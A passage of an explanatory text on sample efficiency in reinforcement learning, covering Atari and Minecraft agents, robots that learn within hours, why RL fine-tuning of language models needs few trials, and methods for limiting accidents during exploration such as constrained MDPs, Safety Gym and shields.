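*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) emphasises that BBF reached superhuman scores with little computation and was not the first to reach them. Even a weakened version, after 50,000 interactions, outperformed many recent algorithms that had used all 100,000. Feigenbaum and colleagues averaged the estimates of five BBF networks, which raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% at a replay ratio of 2 but took about eight times as much computation. A single network of roughly the same total size took 14 times as much and scored only 72%, probably because it fitted its small stock of data too closely.

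*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extends the approach from games to simulated robots with continuous movements. Given 50,000 to 200,000 interactions, it matched or beat the best earlier methods in most comparisons and outscored DreamerV3 by a wide margin.

### Dreamer in Minecraft

Danijar Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer to work on many kinds of tasks without being tuned for each one. It compresses what it observes into a short list of numbers, learns to predict how the list changes, and trains its policy on simulated runs of 15 steps. The runs are too short for prediction errors to accumulate much, and Dreamer separately estimates the reward that would follow the last step.

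Dreamer's best-known result is in the game *Minecraft*, where a player who wants a diamond must first collect wood, make tools, mine iron and smelt it. Dreamer was the first agent to find diamonds from scratch without human examples. It trained for 100 million steps, a thousand times the Atari budget and about 58 days of play at 20 steps per second. The agent received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, and the researchers made blocks break faster so the agent did not have to hold down a button for hundreds of steps. People usually find a diamond within their first hours of play, but they can read a guide and already know what a pickaxe is for.

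A later version, Dreamer 4, reached diamonds in 2025 without interacting with the game during training. It could do this because it learned its model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside that model. It succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts, which is still notable for a task this long.

### Robots that learn within hours

On a physical robot, interactions take more resources than computation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI* that each real attempt uses up time, equipment, energy and often the attention of a person who supervises or puts things back. A failure may damage an object or leave the robot in a position it cannot continue from.

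World models helped with this problem early on. In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran Dreamer, which learns a world model, directly on a four-legged robot that started on its back. Within an hour, the robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk, without a simulator or anyone resetting it. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly.

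Precise work with the hands is harder because random movements almost never push a memory card into its slot. A demonstration removes most of this search. If a lock takes 20 steps to open, with four possible actions at each step, opening it by random actions takes about a trillion episodes. A recording of the first 15 correct steps reduces this to 4⁵ = 1,024 episodes, and a complete recording reduces it to one.

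HIL-SERL ("HIL" stands for "human in the loop"), which another Berkeley team presented in 2024, combines demonstrations with replay and live corrections. A person first guides the arm through the task a few dozen times and trains a small network to recognise success from camera images. This network provides the reward. The robot then practises on its own. When it is about to make a mistake, the person takes over with a hand controller, and both the corrections and the robot's own attempts go into the buffer. Each adjustment of the network that controls the robot uses both demonstrations and practice. As the robot improves, the person intervenes less often.

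The robots learned tasks such as inserting computer parts, fitting a timing belt and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks, and the final policies succeeded in nearly every test. On average, they succeeded about twice as often and finished 1.8 times as fast as policies that only imitated people. At ten actions per second, 2.5 hours is 90,000 interactions, close to the 100,000 allowed in the Atari 100k benchmark. OpenAI's robot hand, by contrast, practised for 13,000 simulated years.

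ConRFT, a method from 2025, also uses human corrections but starts from a large network already trained on recordings from many robots. It averaged a 96.3% success rate on eight tasks after 45 to 90 minutes of practice. Driving researchers similarly add recordings of human driving to self-play, and language models first learn from an enormous amount of human text.

These robots practise one task, at one workbench, with familiar objects. Gao and colleagues note that a skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes, and that a robot can recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it. The demonstrator also determines where practice begins. If every demonstration approaches the slot from the left, the robot may never try a faster approach from the right. If no demonstration shows how to recover a dropped part, the robot has to drop parts during practice to learn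 how. Corrections during practice fill some of these gaps, but a person has to watch throughout, so a thousand tasks of 2.5 hours each would take 2,500 hours of supervision.

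## Why can language models learn from so few trials?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers train one by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible answers of 1,000 tokens. A network that started with random settings and looked for a correct answer by trial and error would almost certainly never earn a reward.

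Language models nevertheless improve within hundreds or thousands of updates. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 200 updates of ordinary reinforcement learning raised one model's success rate on small Sudoku puzzles from 8% to 74%. By comparison, OpenAI Five's network went through about 7 million updates.

Language models can learn from so few trials mainly because reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already been trained, rather than from random settings. In this earlier stage, called pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of human text. The resulting base model already writes grammatical sentences and can often approach a problem in several ways.

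The environment is also unusually simple. Choosing a token only adds it to the text, so the model doesn't have to learn how its actions change the environment. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) therefore treats the task as a contextual bandit, like the clinic described earlier, with the prompt as the context and the whole answer as a single action. Unlike the clinic, which could try all four of its treatments, a language model has too many possible answers to try each one.

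### How much can one reward teach?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a language model very little information. He compares the most a model can learn from each token it processes during pretraining and during reinforcement learning.

Picking one token from a vocabulary takes about 16 bits of information. Once a model has learned how common each token is, the next one carries about 11 bits, and Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 when the model can also use the context. As a check, he divides his estimate of GPT-4's storage capacity, 3 × 10¹³ bits, by about 10¹³ training tokens and again gets 3 bits per token. The close match surprised him because neither learning nor storage is perfectly efficient.

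A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit of information on average for the whole answer. It reaches 1 bit only if the model succeeds half the time, because more predictable results carry less information. For a success rate p, the average per attempt is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The table compares this with the information from seeing the correct answer, which is −log₂ p bits if only one answer is correct.

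| Success rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

The bottom row describes an untrained model that has to name the capital of France in one token. If a text contains the answer, the model gets 16.6 bits at once. With rewards alone, it learns only that each token it tried was wrong, and it needs about 100,000 attempts to find the right one. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes a similar amount of computation, the model spends most of its training in the range where rewards carry almost no information.

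Reinforcement learning gives less information per token when answers are longer. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a plausible answer length for early reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, a thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure. Some software tasks take about a million tokens, which reduces the information per token by another factor of 100.

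Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. A designer can raise the limit for reinforcement learning by giving credit for partial success, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some bits are also more useful than others. For example, the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board counts as information, but few users need a model that can reproduce it.

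Most of what a model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to whether it will solve a given task, whereas a reward depends only on whether it does. Training on correct solutions also teaches irrelevant things, because the model learns to copy accidental details of each solution. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a model trained only to imitate successful Sudoku games solved 29% of new puzzles. After 200 reinforcement learning updates, it solved 97%.

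A few bits of relevant information are enough only if the model is already close to what it has to learn. Picking out one answer among 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ takes about 16,600 bits. But if the base model already gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, making it give that answer every time takes only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. At 0.011 bits per attempt, this takes roughly 870 attempts, close to the 1,000 the model needs on average to find the answer by chance.

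### Coverage

Foster and colleagues measure this closeness with a coverage coefficient, C. For each prompt and answer, they divide the probability that the best policy gives the answer by the probability that the base model gives it. C is the largest of these ratios, so a small C means good coverage.

The best policy here is the one that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. Suppose that the right answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the base model gives the right answer with probability 0.001. If β is 0.1, the best policy gives the right answer 96% of the time and C is about 960. Raising β to 0.2 lowers these figures to 13% and about 130.

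Under the main lower bound, unless a learner asks for nearly as many rewards as there are possible answers, the number of answers it must draw from the model is at least proportional to the smaller of C and a quantity that grows exponentially as β shrinks. This version of the bound assumes that the answers have enough features. The proof uses a case where only one answer is good, the learner doesn't know which, and the base model rarely gives it. The learner can keep drawing from the base model until the good answer appears, or it can search blindly through settings of the model until one makes that answer likely, which takes a number of tries exponential in the number of features.

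A learner can need far fewer rewards than draws. Suppose that the 1,000 typical answers to a problem use 20 different methods, and only the rarest method works. A learner that can recognise the methods needs about 20 rewards, one for each method, but it still has to draw about 1,000 answers to find one that uses the rarest.

The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, works in much the same way. It first draws many pairs of answers from the base model and collects rewards only when a pair differs in a way that earlier pairs did not cover. Because there are only d features, this stage needs a limited number of rewards, however large C is. The algorithm then estimates the reward from the features, draws more answers, favours those with high estimates, and collects rewards on them to correct the estimates. It ignores any estimate for which the first stage provided too little data.

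The number of rewards SpannerSampling needs grows roughly as d² and does not depend on C, but the number of draws is proportional to C. Simpler methods that request a reward for every answer they draw can need on the order of C rewards. Foster and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, changing only the training objective cannot reduce the number of rewards without an impractical amount of computation. The learner has to use extra computation to choose among draws, and the finished policy still needs up to about C draws for each answer it gives.

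These results assume a simplified model in which training changes only the last layer. Training a real model changes the whole network, and practice on one problem can improve its answers to others. The bound is best read as an explanation of why a model needs many trials when it is rarely right. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to find its first right answer, or 10 million tokens if each answer is 10,000 tokens long. If it is right once in a billion attempts, it needs 10 trillion tokens, which is Ord's estimate for all of GPT-4's pretraining.

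Wrong answers to a maths problem cost only computation, so developers can afford a great many of them. (This does not hold for agents that act on outside computers during training, which a later section covers.)

### When every attempt fails

Many developers use a training method called GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. If all the answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

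If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains no right answer 98% of the time, and a group of 512 contains none 60% of the time. Training can still make progress if it includes many such problems. With 512 prompts and 16 answers each, an update draws 8,192 answers, about eight of them right, and what the model learns from those eight may help it solve the other problems.

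A model can also find right answers by starting from part of an earlier attempt. As with the combination lock, this saves many attempts if the model can identify how far the earlier one was correct. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind that requires coverage of single steps instead of whole answers, but they also make an additional assumption about the form of the best policy. A language model can always resume from a partial answer, so it has the weaker kind of simulator, which can return to states already visited.

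However, it usually can't tell which partial answers are promising. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's uncertainty as a guide. When every answer in a group is wrong, its method picks the partial answer that the model wrote with the least uncertainty and has the model continue from there in a later batch. In a test on 600 partial answers to hard problems, this signal was the best of the 21 compared, but its correlation with later success was only about 0.23.

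The method also gives a bonus to correct answers that differ from earlier correct answers to the same problem. On six sets of maths problems, the full method raised the average success rate of a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) from 47.1% with GRPO to 52.0%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. Restarts alone lowered that share by 1.2 points, probably because the model kept returning to similar partial answers. Adding the bonus gave it a wider range of partial answers to return to.

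These methods still need the base model to produce something worth continuing. In Laidlaw and colleagues' account of random exploration, a task is easy if the results of ordinary continuations show which early choices are good. A pretrained model's continuations are far better than random ones, so even a task thousands of tokens long may need little exploration.

### Choosing which answers to check

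When rewards are based on human judgments, the number of labels matters more than the number of draws. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person typically sees two answers and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and then supplies the rewards that train the language model.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tried to make each choice more informative. They trained a Google model with 9 billion parameters and updated it after every 64 choices. For each prompt, their algorithm draws 16 answers, and 100 small networks estimate which answer in each pair a person would prefer. The algorithm then asks for a choice between the two answers for which these estimates differ most. If a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, the algorithm might pick "positive" and "neutral" rather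 than "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", because a choice between two answers with the same meaning would provide almost no information.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this algorithm matched a standard method that had used 200,000. The standard method collected all its choices on answers from the starting model, so part of the gain came from updating the model along the way. Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate from fitted curves to project a 1,000-fold gain, with the algorithm needing a million choices to match the standard method's billion. Testing that projection would require giving the standard method 5,000 times as many choices as it had in the experiment.

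The comparison used a larger model, trained on real human choices, in place of human raters, both to provide the labels and to evaluate the finished models. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore shows that the algorithm can learn one model's preferences quickly, but human raters may be harder to predict. The algorithm also reduces the need for labels much more than the need for computation. It samples 16 answers for each label and another 16 for further training, so 20,000 labels require about 640,000 answers.

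*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) also reports a gain in checking answers but not in drawing them, using a simple measure of novelty. As a language model reads or writes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text. Tuyls and colleagues average these lists over the whole answer and repeatedly pick the answer least like those already picked. With a model of 14 billion parameters, this improved the efficiency of checking by more than 50% on four of the five sets of maths and programming problems. It saved no computation, because the model had to write the full pool of answers first.

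Novelty-based selection almost always helped the strongest models, while the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained nothing or got worse, perhaps because its internal numbers described the answers less well. The method also worked poorly when sampling was very random, because incoherent answers look novel too. The largest gain came in a test with proteins, where random selection needed an average of 240 candidates to find a plausible one and novelty-based selection needed 7. The test used a prediction program instead of laboratory work to judge plausibility. If laboratory results matched the program's predictions, the method would save many expensive tests, although the protein model still had to generate 2,048 candidates per prompt.

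### Letting a small network explore

Some tasks hardly resemble anything in the pretraining text. Wang and colleagues tested language models on puzzles such as a small Rubik's Cube, Sudoku, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. A language model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 200 updates of direct training raised its score only to 0.38. On a cube scrambled with three turns, the model's success rate rose from 4% to 14%.

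SCOUT uses tiny "scout" networks, with about 10,000 parameters, for the early trial and error. A scout receives the puzzle as numbers, chooses directly among the legal moves, and learns with DQN or PPO, the algorithms from the earlier game experiments. A program converts the scout's games into text, which the language model learns to imitate before practising on its own. Imitation raised the average score to 0.73, and practice then raised it to 0.86. On the scrambled cube, the final success rate was 90%.

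For the cube, the scout trained for about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The language model then needed 9.6 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 24 hours when trained directly. SCOUT still used trial and error, but it moved most of the trials to a network that could run them with little computation. The recorded games gave the language model the coverage it lacked.

The scout didn't have to be very good. In another test, Wang and colleagues stopped its training after a tenth of the usual time, when it solved only 34% of the scrambled cubes. Yet the language model eventually solved 60%. But all of these puzzles have a fast simulator and a short list of legal moves. A scout of this size could not explore ways to write a legal brief or repair a large program.

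### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Because reinforcement learning depends so much on the base model, researchers disagree about whether it teaches language models anything new or mostly makes them more reliable at what they could already do. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening.

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B once in 100 attempts. Its average pass@1 is about 26%, but its average pass@256 is 96% because it almost always solves both problems within 256 attempts. If training makes it perfect at A but useless at B, both averages become 50%. The trained model is more likely to be right on a single attempt, but it can solve fewer problems.

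Yue and colleagues reported this kind of pattern in 2025, and Tuyls and colleagues found it again in their own experiments. Standard GRPO training improved pass@k for small k, but the base model did better when k was large. The trained model's answers were also more typical of what the base model would write, as one would expect from sharpening.

*ProRL*, another 2025 paper, argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if training continues for long enough. Its follow-up, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that progress levelled off after about 3,000 updates and attributes this to the small number of attempts per prompt.

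Probabilities must add up to 1, so when training makes one answer more likely, others become less likely. A correct answer missing from the current group of attempts can lose probability this way. If an answer has a probability of 1%, a group of 16 attempts misses it 85% of the time, and a group of 512 misses it 0.6% of the time. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with 10,000 correct tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000, training with small groups made some correct tokens less likely, but this stopped happening when the groups were large enough.

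They then continued training the stalled 1.5-billion-parameter model with either 16 or 512 attempts per prompt. The table gives its scores before and after.

| Training | Hours on 64 graphics processors | Maths | Programming | Logic and other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first 3,000 updates | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts per prompt | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts per prompt | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
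| 512 attempts per prompt | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Larger groups did better for the same training time, but only slightly. When Liu and colleagues compared over 10,000 individual results after about 140 hours of training with each method, the difference in pass@1 was a third of a percentage point. These figures show that the model had not reached a fixed limit, but they are weak evidence of new abilities, because sharpening also raises pass@1. The team tested no group sizes between 16 and 512 on a language model, so it is unclear how large a group needs to be.

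Tuyls and colleagues found more direct evidence when they added their novelty bonus to the reward during training. The resulting model matched or exceeded the base model's pass@k even for large k. On problems from a difficult 2024 maths competition, it did as well with 80 attempts as the GRPO model with 256. Its answers were also less typical of the base model. It therefore seems that common training methods cause the loss of rarely solved problems and that better exploration can at least partly correct it.

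The two sides are partly arguing about how rare an ability must be before training for it to count as new afterwards. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking almost no answer is new. But a test that allows 256 attempts will usually miss an ability that shows up once in 10,000. If training makes that ability reliable, one researcher can call it new and another can call it sharpening. The distinction may not matter much to a user, but it matters to a developer because coverage predicts how fast training will be. Training should be fast for abilities that show up once in 100 attempts and hopeless for those that show up once in 10²⁰, unless the model can reach them through easier steps or learn them from somebody else's examples.

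### What more training buys

Researchers also disagree about how much developers can gain by spending more on reinforcement learning. Ord expects it to become less efficient as tasks grow longer, because a longer attempt that still ends in a single pass or fail gives the model less information per token. At the same success rate, an episode of a million tokens takes about 100 times as much computation as one of 10,000 but provides no more information.

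The returns on training have been fairly predictable, which is one reason for optimism. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 63 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. A model's failure rate on test problems fell as a power of the computation used to train it. Curves fitted to the smaller models predicted how efficiently the largest would learn, and a second family of models followed curves of the same form.

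Even when the failure rate follows a power law exactly, reducing it further can take very large increases in computation. For illustration, if the failure rate is proportional to the computation raised to the power −0.1, ten times the computation lowers the failure rate by about a fifth. Cutting the rate from 40% to 20% then takes about 1,000 times the computation, and cutting it from 40% to 10% takes about a million times. Tan and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against a sudden stop in progress within the range they tested, but they do not refute Ord's claim that each further gain will take much more computation.

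Larger models learned more from the same computation and from the same number of problems, although this advantage grew slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. With limited computation, the 32-billion-parameter model at first did better than the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more updates. Models that saw each problem up to 25 times did about as well as models that saw more problems fewer times, if the total practice was the same. Models that saw each problem 100 times began to overfit.

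Ord guesses that the low information content of rewards will limit the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. His example is DeepMind's game agents, which became superhuman at the games they practised but could not transfer the skill to other games. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose individually, while reinforcement learning covers the tasks that developers select.

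Tan and colleagues' results fit this guess. Training on maths problems improved scores on other sets of maths problems, from school exercises to competition questions. Scores in programming and science barely changed, and the larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. SCOUT gives some evidence of transfer between more similar tasks. A model that had practised only on cubes scrambled with up to three turns solved 45% of cubes scrambled with five. A model that learned five kinds of puzzle in sequence kept most of its earlier skill, but it had first imitated the scouts' games from all five, so it was already familiar with each later puzzle.

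## How many mistakes does learning cost, and can they be limited?

When a language model gives a wrong answer in training, its developers lose a little computation, but a delivery robot that learns by trial and error scrapes walls and knocks things over. If someone can repair the damage and let the robot try again, its designer will want to know how many accidents to expect and whether the robot could learn with fewer.

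### How many bad decisions a learner can make

Kakade proved that a learner can, with high probability, keep the number of steps on which it does more than ε worse than the best policy below a fixed limit, however long it goes on acting. This number is called the "sample complexity of exploration". The proof uses a version of R-max, an early optimistic algorithm. R-max treats an action in a given state as unknown until the learner has tried it m times, and assumes that unknown actions lead to the highest possible reward.

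Suppose the agent's current plan is more than ε worse than the best policy. The agent overrates whatever it doesn't know, so it must have rated the plan at least as highly as the best policy. Its estimates for known actions are accurate, so the plan can fall this far short of its rating only if it has a chance of roughly ε of reaching something unknown. Every mistake therefore brings some chance of learning, and the agent can learn only a limited number of times, which limits how many mistakes it is likely to make.

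The small maze has 100 × 4 = 400 combinations of square and move. If the agent must try each combination 1,000 times to know it, it can try unknown combinations at most 400,000 times. If each bad attempt has a 5% chance of reaching an unknown combination, the agent can make about 400,000 / 0.05 = 8 million bad attempts. At 20 steps each, that is 160 million bad steps.

The number of tries m also grows with the size of the task. If the total reward is at most 1, Kakade's bound grows as S²AH³/ε³, so doubling the number of actions doubles it, doubling the number of states multiplies it by four, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight. Later algorithms have lower bounds for small ε, of order SAH/ε² bad episodes, which is the same order as the sample complexity. Only one of the 1,536 combinations in the tree is right, so nearly every episode of the search is a mistake.

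None of these bounds limits when the mistakes happen. If the agent starts in a far corner of the maze only once in 10,000 episodes, it may make its first mistakes there long after it seems to have finished learning.

### Seventy crashes

Suppose a robot can choose between a route on which it crashes in 1% of runs and one on which it crashes in 0.5%. If a crash reduces the reward by 1, choosing the first route counts as a mistake in Kakade's sense only when ε is below 0.005, and 99% of these mistakes end without a crash.

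The robot can't find out which route is safer without crashing. Suppose its designer wants a test that wrongly reports a difference at most 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a difference of this size 80% of the time. The standard formula gives about 4,700 runs on each route. The robot will crash about 47 times on one and 23 times on the other, or 70 times in total.

| Crash rates | Runs on each route | Total crashes |
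|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 70 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 471,000 | 71 |
| 1% and 0.9% | 148,000 | 2,800 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 1,060 | 12 |

In the second row, both routes are a hundred times safer. The test takes a hundred times as many runs, but the number of crashes hardly changes. For rare crashes with rates p₁ and p₂, the total is approximately

crashes ≈ 7.85 × ((p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂))²,

which depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Safer routes therefore spread the crashes over a longer period without reducing how many the comparison needs. A small improvement takes far more crashes to detect than a large one, as the third row shows.

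How many of the 70 crashes were caused by learning depends on whether the robot would have made the runs anyway. If it had deliveries to make, it would have crashed about 47 times even using only the safer route, so the test caused about 23 extra crashes. If it made the runs only for the test, the test caused all 70.

The robot can learn from fewer crashes if it also learns from other events, such as near misses. Suppose it passes within a centimetre of a wall a hundred times as often as it hits one, on both routes. For the crash rates in the second row, the designer could then compare the routes by their near misses after 4,700 runs on each and expect fewer than one crash. This works only if near misses predict crashes. Most methods for learning safely rely on a similar assumption to let the agent judge a danger without experiencing it.

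### A budget for harm

In a constrained Markov decision process, the environment returns a cost at each step alongside the reward, and the designer sets a limit on the expected total cost. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the limit. The designer doesn't have to decide how much reward an accident is worth, as they would if they subtracted a penalty from the reward for every accident.

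For example, a fast route might bring a reward of 10 with four collisions per run, and a slow route a reward of 6 with none. If the limit is an average of one collision per run, the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 7. Unlike an ordinary task, this one requires a random choice. No fixed penalty per collision would produce this mix of routes. If the penalty is less than 1 unit of reward, the agent always prefers the fast route, and if it is more, always the slow one.

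The example also shows that a limit on average cost does not limit the cost of each run. A quarter of the runs have four collisions, which is four times the budget. A policy that scratches the paint in every run can have the same expected cost as one that wrecks the robot in one run out of a thousand.

The limit may also not apply during training, because the usual definition requires only the final policy to satisfy it. Many algorithms still use a penalty, which they raise only after the agent exceeds the budget and lower otherwise. Even an agent that stays within its budget from the first episode can do a lot of harm in total. A budget of 0.01 crashes per episode allows 100 crashes over 10,000 episodes. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) points out that most existing methods guarantee safety only after learning has converged,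 or only on average. Neither guarantee is enough if a single violation can do damage.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI researchers Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019 to test constrained learning. In its simulated tasks, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. The robot receives reward for progress and a separate cost for steps on which it touches something it shouldn't.

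Agents trained without a budget learned to score highly by driving through hazards when that was quicker. More practice did not change this, because their reward did not discourage it. Agents with a budget earned less reward but could bring their costs close to the limit, at least with the simpler robots. A simple method with an adjustable penalty did this more reliably than constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a more elaborate algorithm designed to stay within the budget at every update.

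The standard budget was a cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, and training with the simpler robots lasted 10 million steps. An agent that used exactly its budget in every episode would accumulate a cost of 250,000 during training. Ray and colleagues recommended also reporting the average cost over all of training, because two agents that end up equally safe may have accumulated very different costs while learning.

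*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why agents exceed their cost budgets in training, which is that they favor actions whose costs they have underestimated. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the agent's estimate for each is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. An agent minimizing cost picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. With four such actions, it averages 8.25, although the true cost is still 10.

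Gao and colleagues compared estimated costs with actual costs averaged over 1,000 episodes, for both CPO and an adjustable-penalty method. Both methods consistently underestimated the costs. In the proposed remedy, the agent keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles one of them. The paper reports far fewer violations with about the same reward. However, the memory starts empty, so the agent must enter unsafe states before it can learn to avoid similar ones.

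### Starting from a policy that is already safe

An agent can avoid some of these first accidents if somebody gives it a cautious policy to fall back on. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, SOOPER, that lets an agent experiment as long as it can still safely hand control back to such a policy.

Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. With a budget of 10, a cost so far of 4 and an estimate of 5, the total is 9, so the agent may take the action. If the estimate were 7, the total would be 11, and the cautious policy would take over for the rest of the episode. (The actual calculation gives later costs less weight.) The estimate comes from several neural networks that predict what will happen next, and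 it rises when their predictions disagree.

Between episodes, the agent practises inside this learned world model, where accidents do no harm. A simulated run ends wherever the cautious policy would have had to take over, and the agent then receives only the reward it could expect from that policy. It learns to avoid such situations if it can get more reward otherwise. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to gather information that may later show that more of its options are safe.

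The guarantee assumes that the true environment is among those the agent initially considers possible, that the cautious policy stays within the budget in all of them, and that the true environment changes smoothly, within known limits. With high probability, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every training episode, and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Because the guarantee limits only the expected cost, the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the budget.

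Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that chose its actions 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simple physics simulator. Over five repetitions, training roughly doubled that policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. The paper reports the cost as an average over the repetitions, with its standard error, so the car may still have hit tyres. SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the budget in all five simulated tasks. Two of the competing methods were standard constrained algorithms that started from the same cautious policy but had no protection during training.

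### Checking a plan against several models

An agent can also be cautious by planning with many models of the environment at once. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample a set of models that fit what is known so far, and allow a policy only if its expected cost is within the limit in every model. If nine models predict that a car will stop before it reaches some tyres and one predicts that it will hit them, averaging the predictions might make the plan look acceptable, but this method rejects it.

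As the agent gathers data, it corrects the models that no longer fit, and the range of permitted policies grows. The method also requires each policy to visit enough uncertain situations to gather useful data. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the agent follows it unchanged. Exploration ends when no permitted policy would be informative enough.

The guarantee requires that the designer know a limit on how wrong the initial model can be, and that at least one policy be safe in every environment within that limit. If at least one of the models is also close to reality, then with high probability the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Having one that close can take very many models. If each has a 1% chance of being close enough, the agent needs about 300 to be 95% sure that one of them is, and about 3 million if the chance is one in a million.

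In practice, Vignola and colleagues used 30 models for two simulated balancing tasks and 5 neural networks for harder ones. With a pendulum, none of their three ways of sampling the models exceeded the budget. With a pole on a moving cart, one of the three exceeded the budget of 1.5 by an average of 0.025 in its worst attempts. Average final rewards on the cart task were nearly identical, between −274.8 and −275.1. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks.

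The hardware test used the same kind of race car. The agent first learned its models from 25,000 recorded steps of a safe but mediocre policy, then practised for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. Safety was measured by the energy lost in collisions, with a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. The agent improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while the version with only the average estimate lost more energy in collisions. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because the agent's models were neural networks and the theorem applies to a more tractable kind of model. The experiment was also too short to rule out rare crashes. If one episode in a thousand ended in a serious crash, there would be an 80% chance of seeing none in all 225 episodes.

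### Blocking unsafe steps

A shield checks each action the agent proposes and either allows it or replaces it with a safe one. In the original form, the designer specifies which states are forbidden, and a program works out in advance which actions could lead to them. The agent can learn by any method, since the shield does not depend on how well it has learned. SOOPER's cautious policy has a similar role, but it intervenes to keep the average cost down, whereas a shield normally forbids particular states.

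Murali and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, can be seen as a shield that relaxes as the agent learns. In their example, a Mars rover has an accurate model of where each move will take it but no map of which ground is safe. It starts in a small area known to be safe and measures the ground as it goes. The designer supplies a limit on how fast safety can change with distance. If a spot is at least 6 units above the danger threshold, and safety changes by at most 2 units per metre, everything within 3 metres is safe too. The rover may enter such ground only if it can get back to the area already known to be safe.

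This guarantee is stronger than a budget because it covers individual runs and the whole training period. With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state. In tests on artificial grids and recorded Martian terrain, the algorithm had no violations and found nearly three times as many safe locations as an earlier method, with less computation. However, the rover collects reward late because it first explores only to learn which ground is safe, and pursues reward once its remaining uncertainty is small enough.

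This problem is much easier than driving because the effects of each move are known. A shield for a road vehicle would also have to predict what other drivers will do. A shield designed to allow for the possibility that any of them might swerve at any moment would hardly let the vehicle move.

### What caution costs

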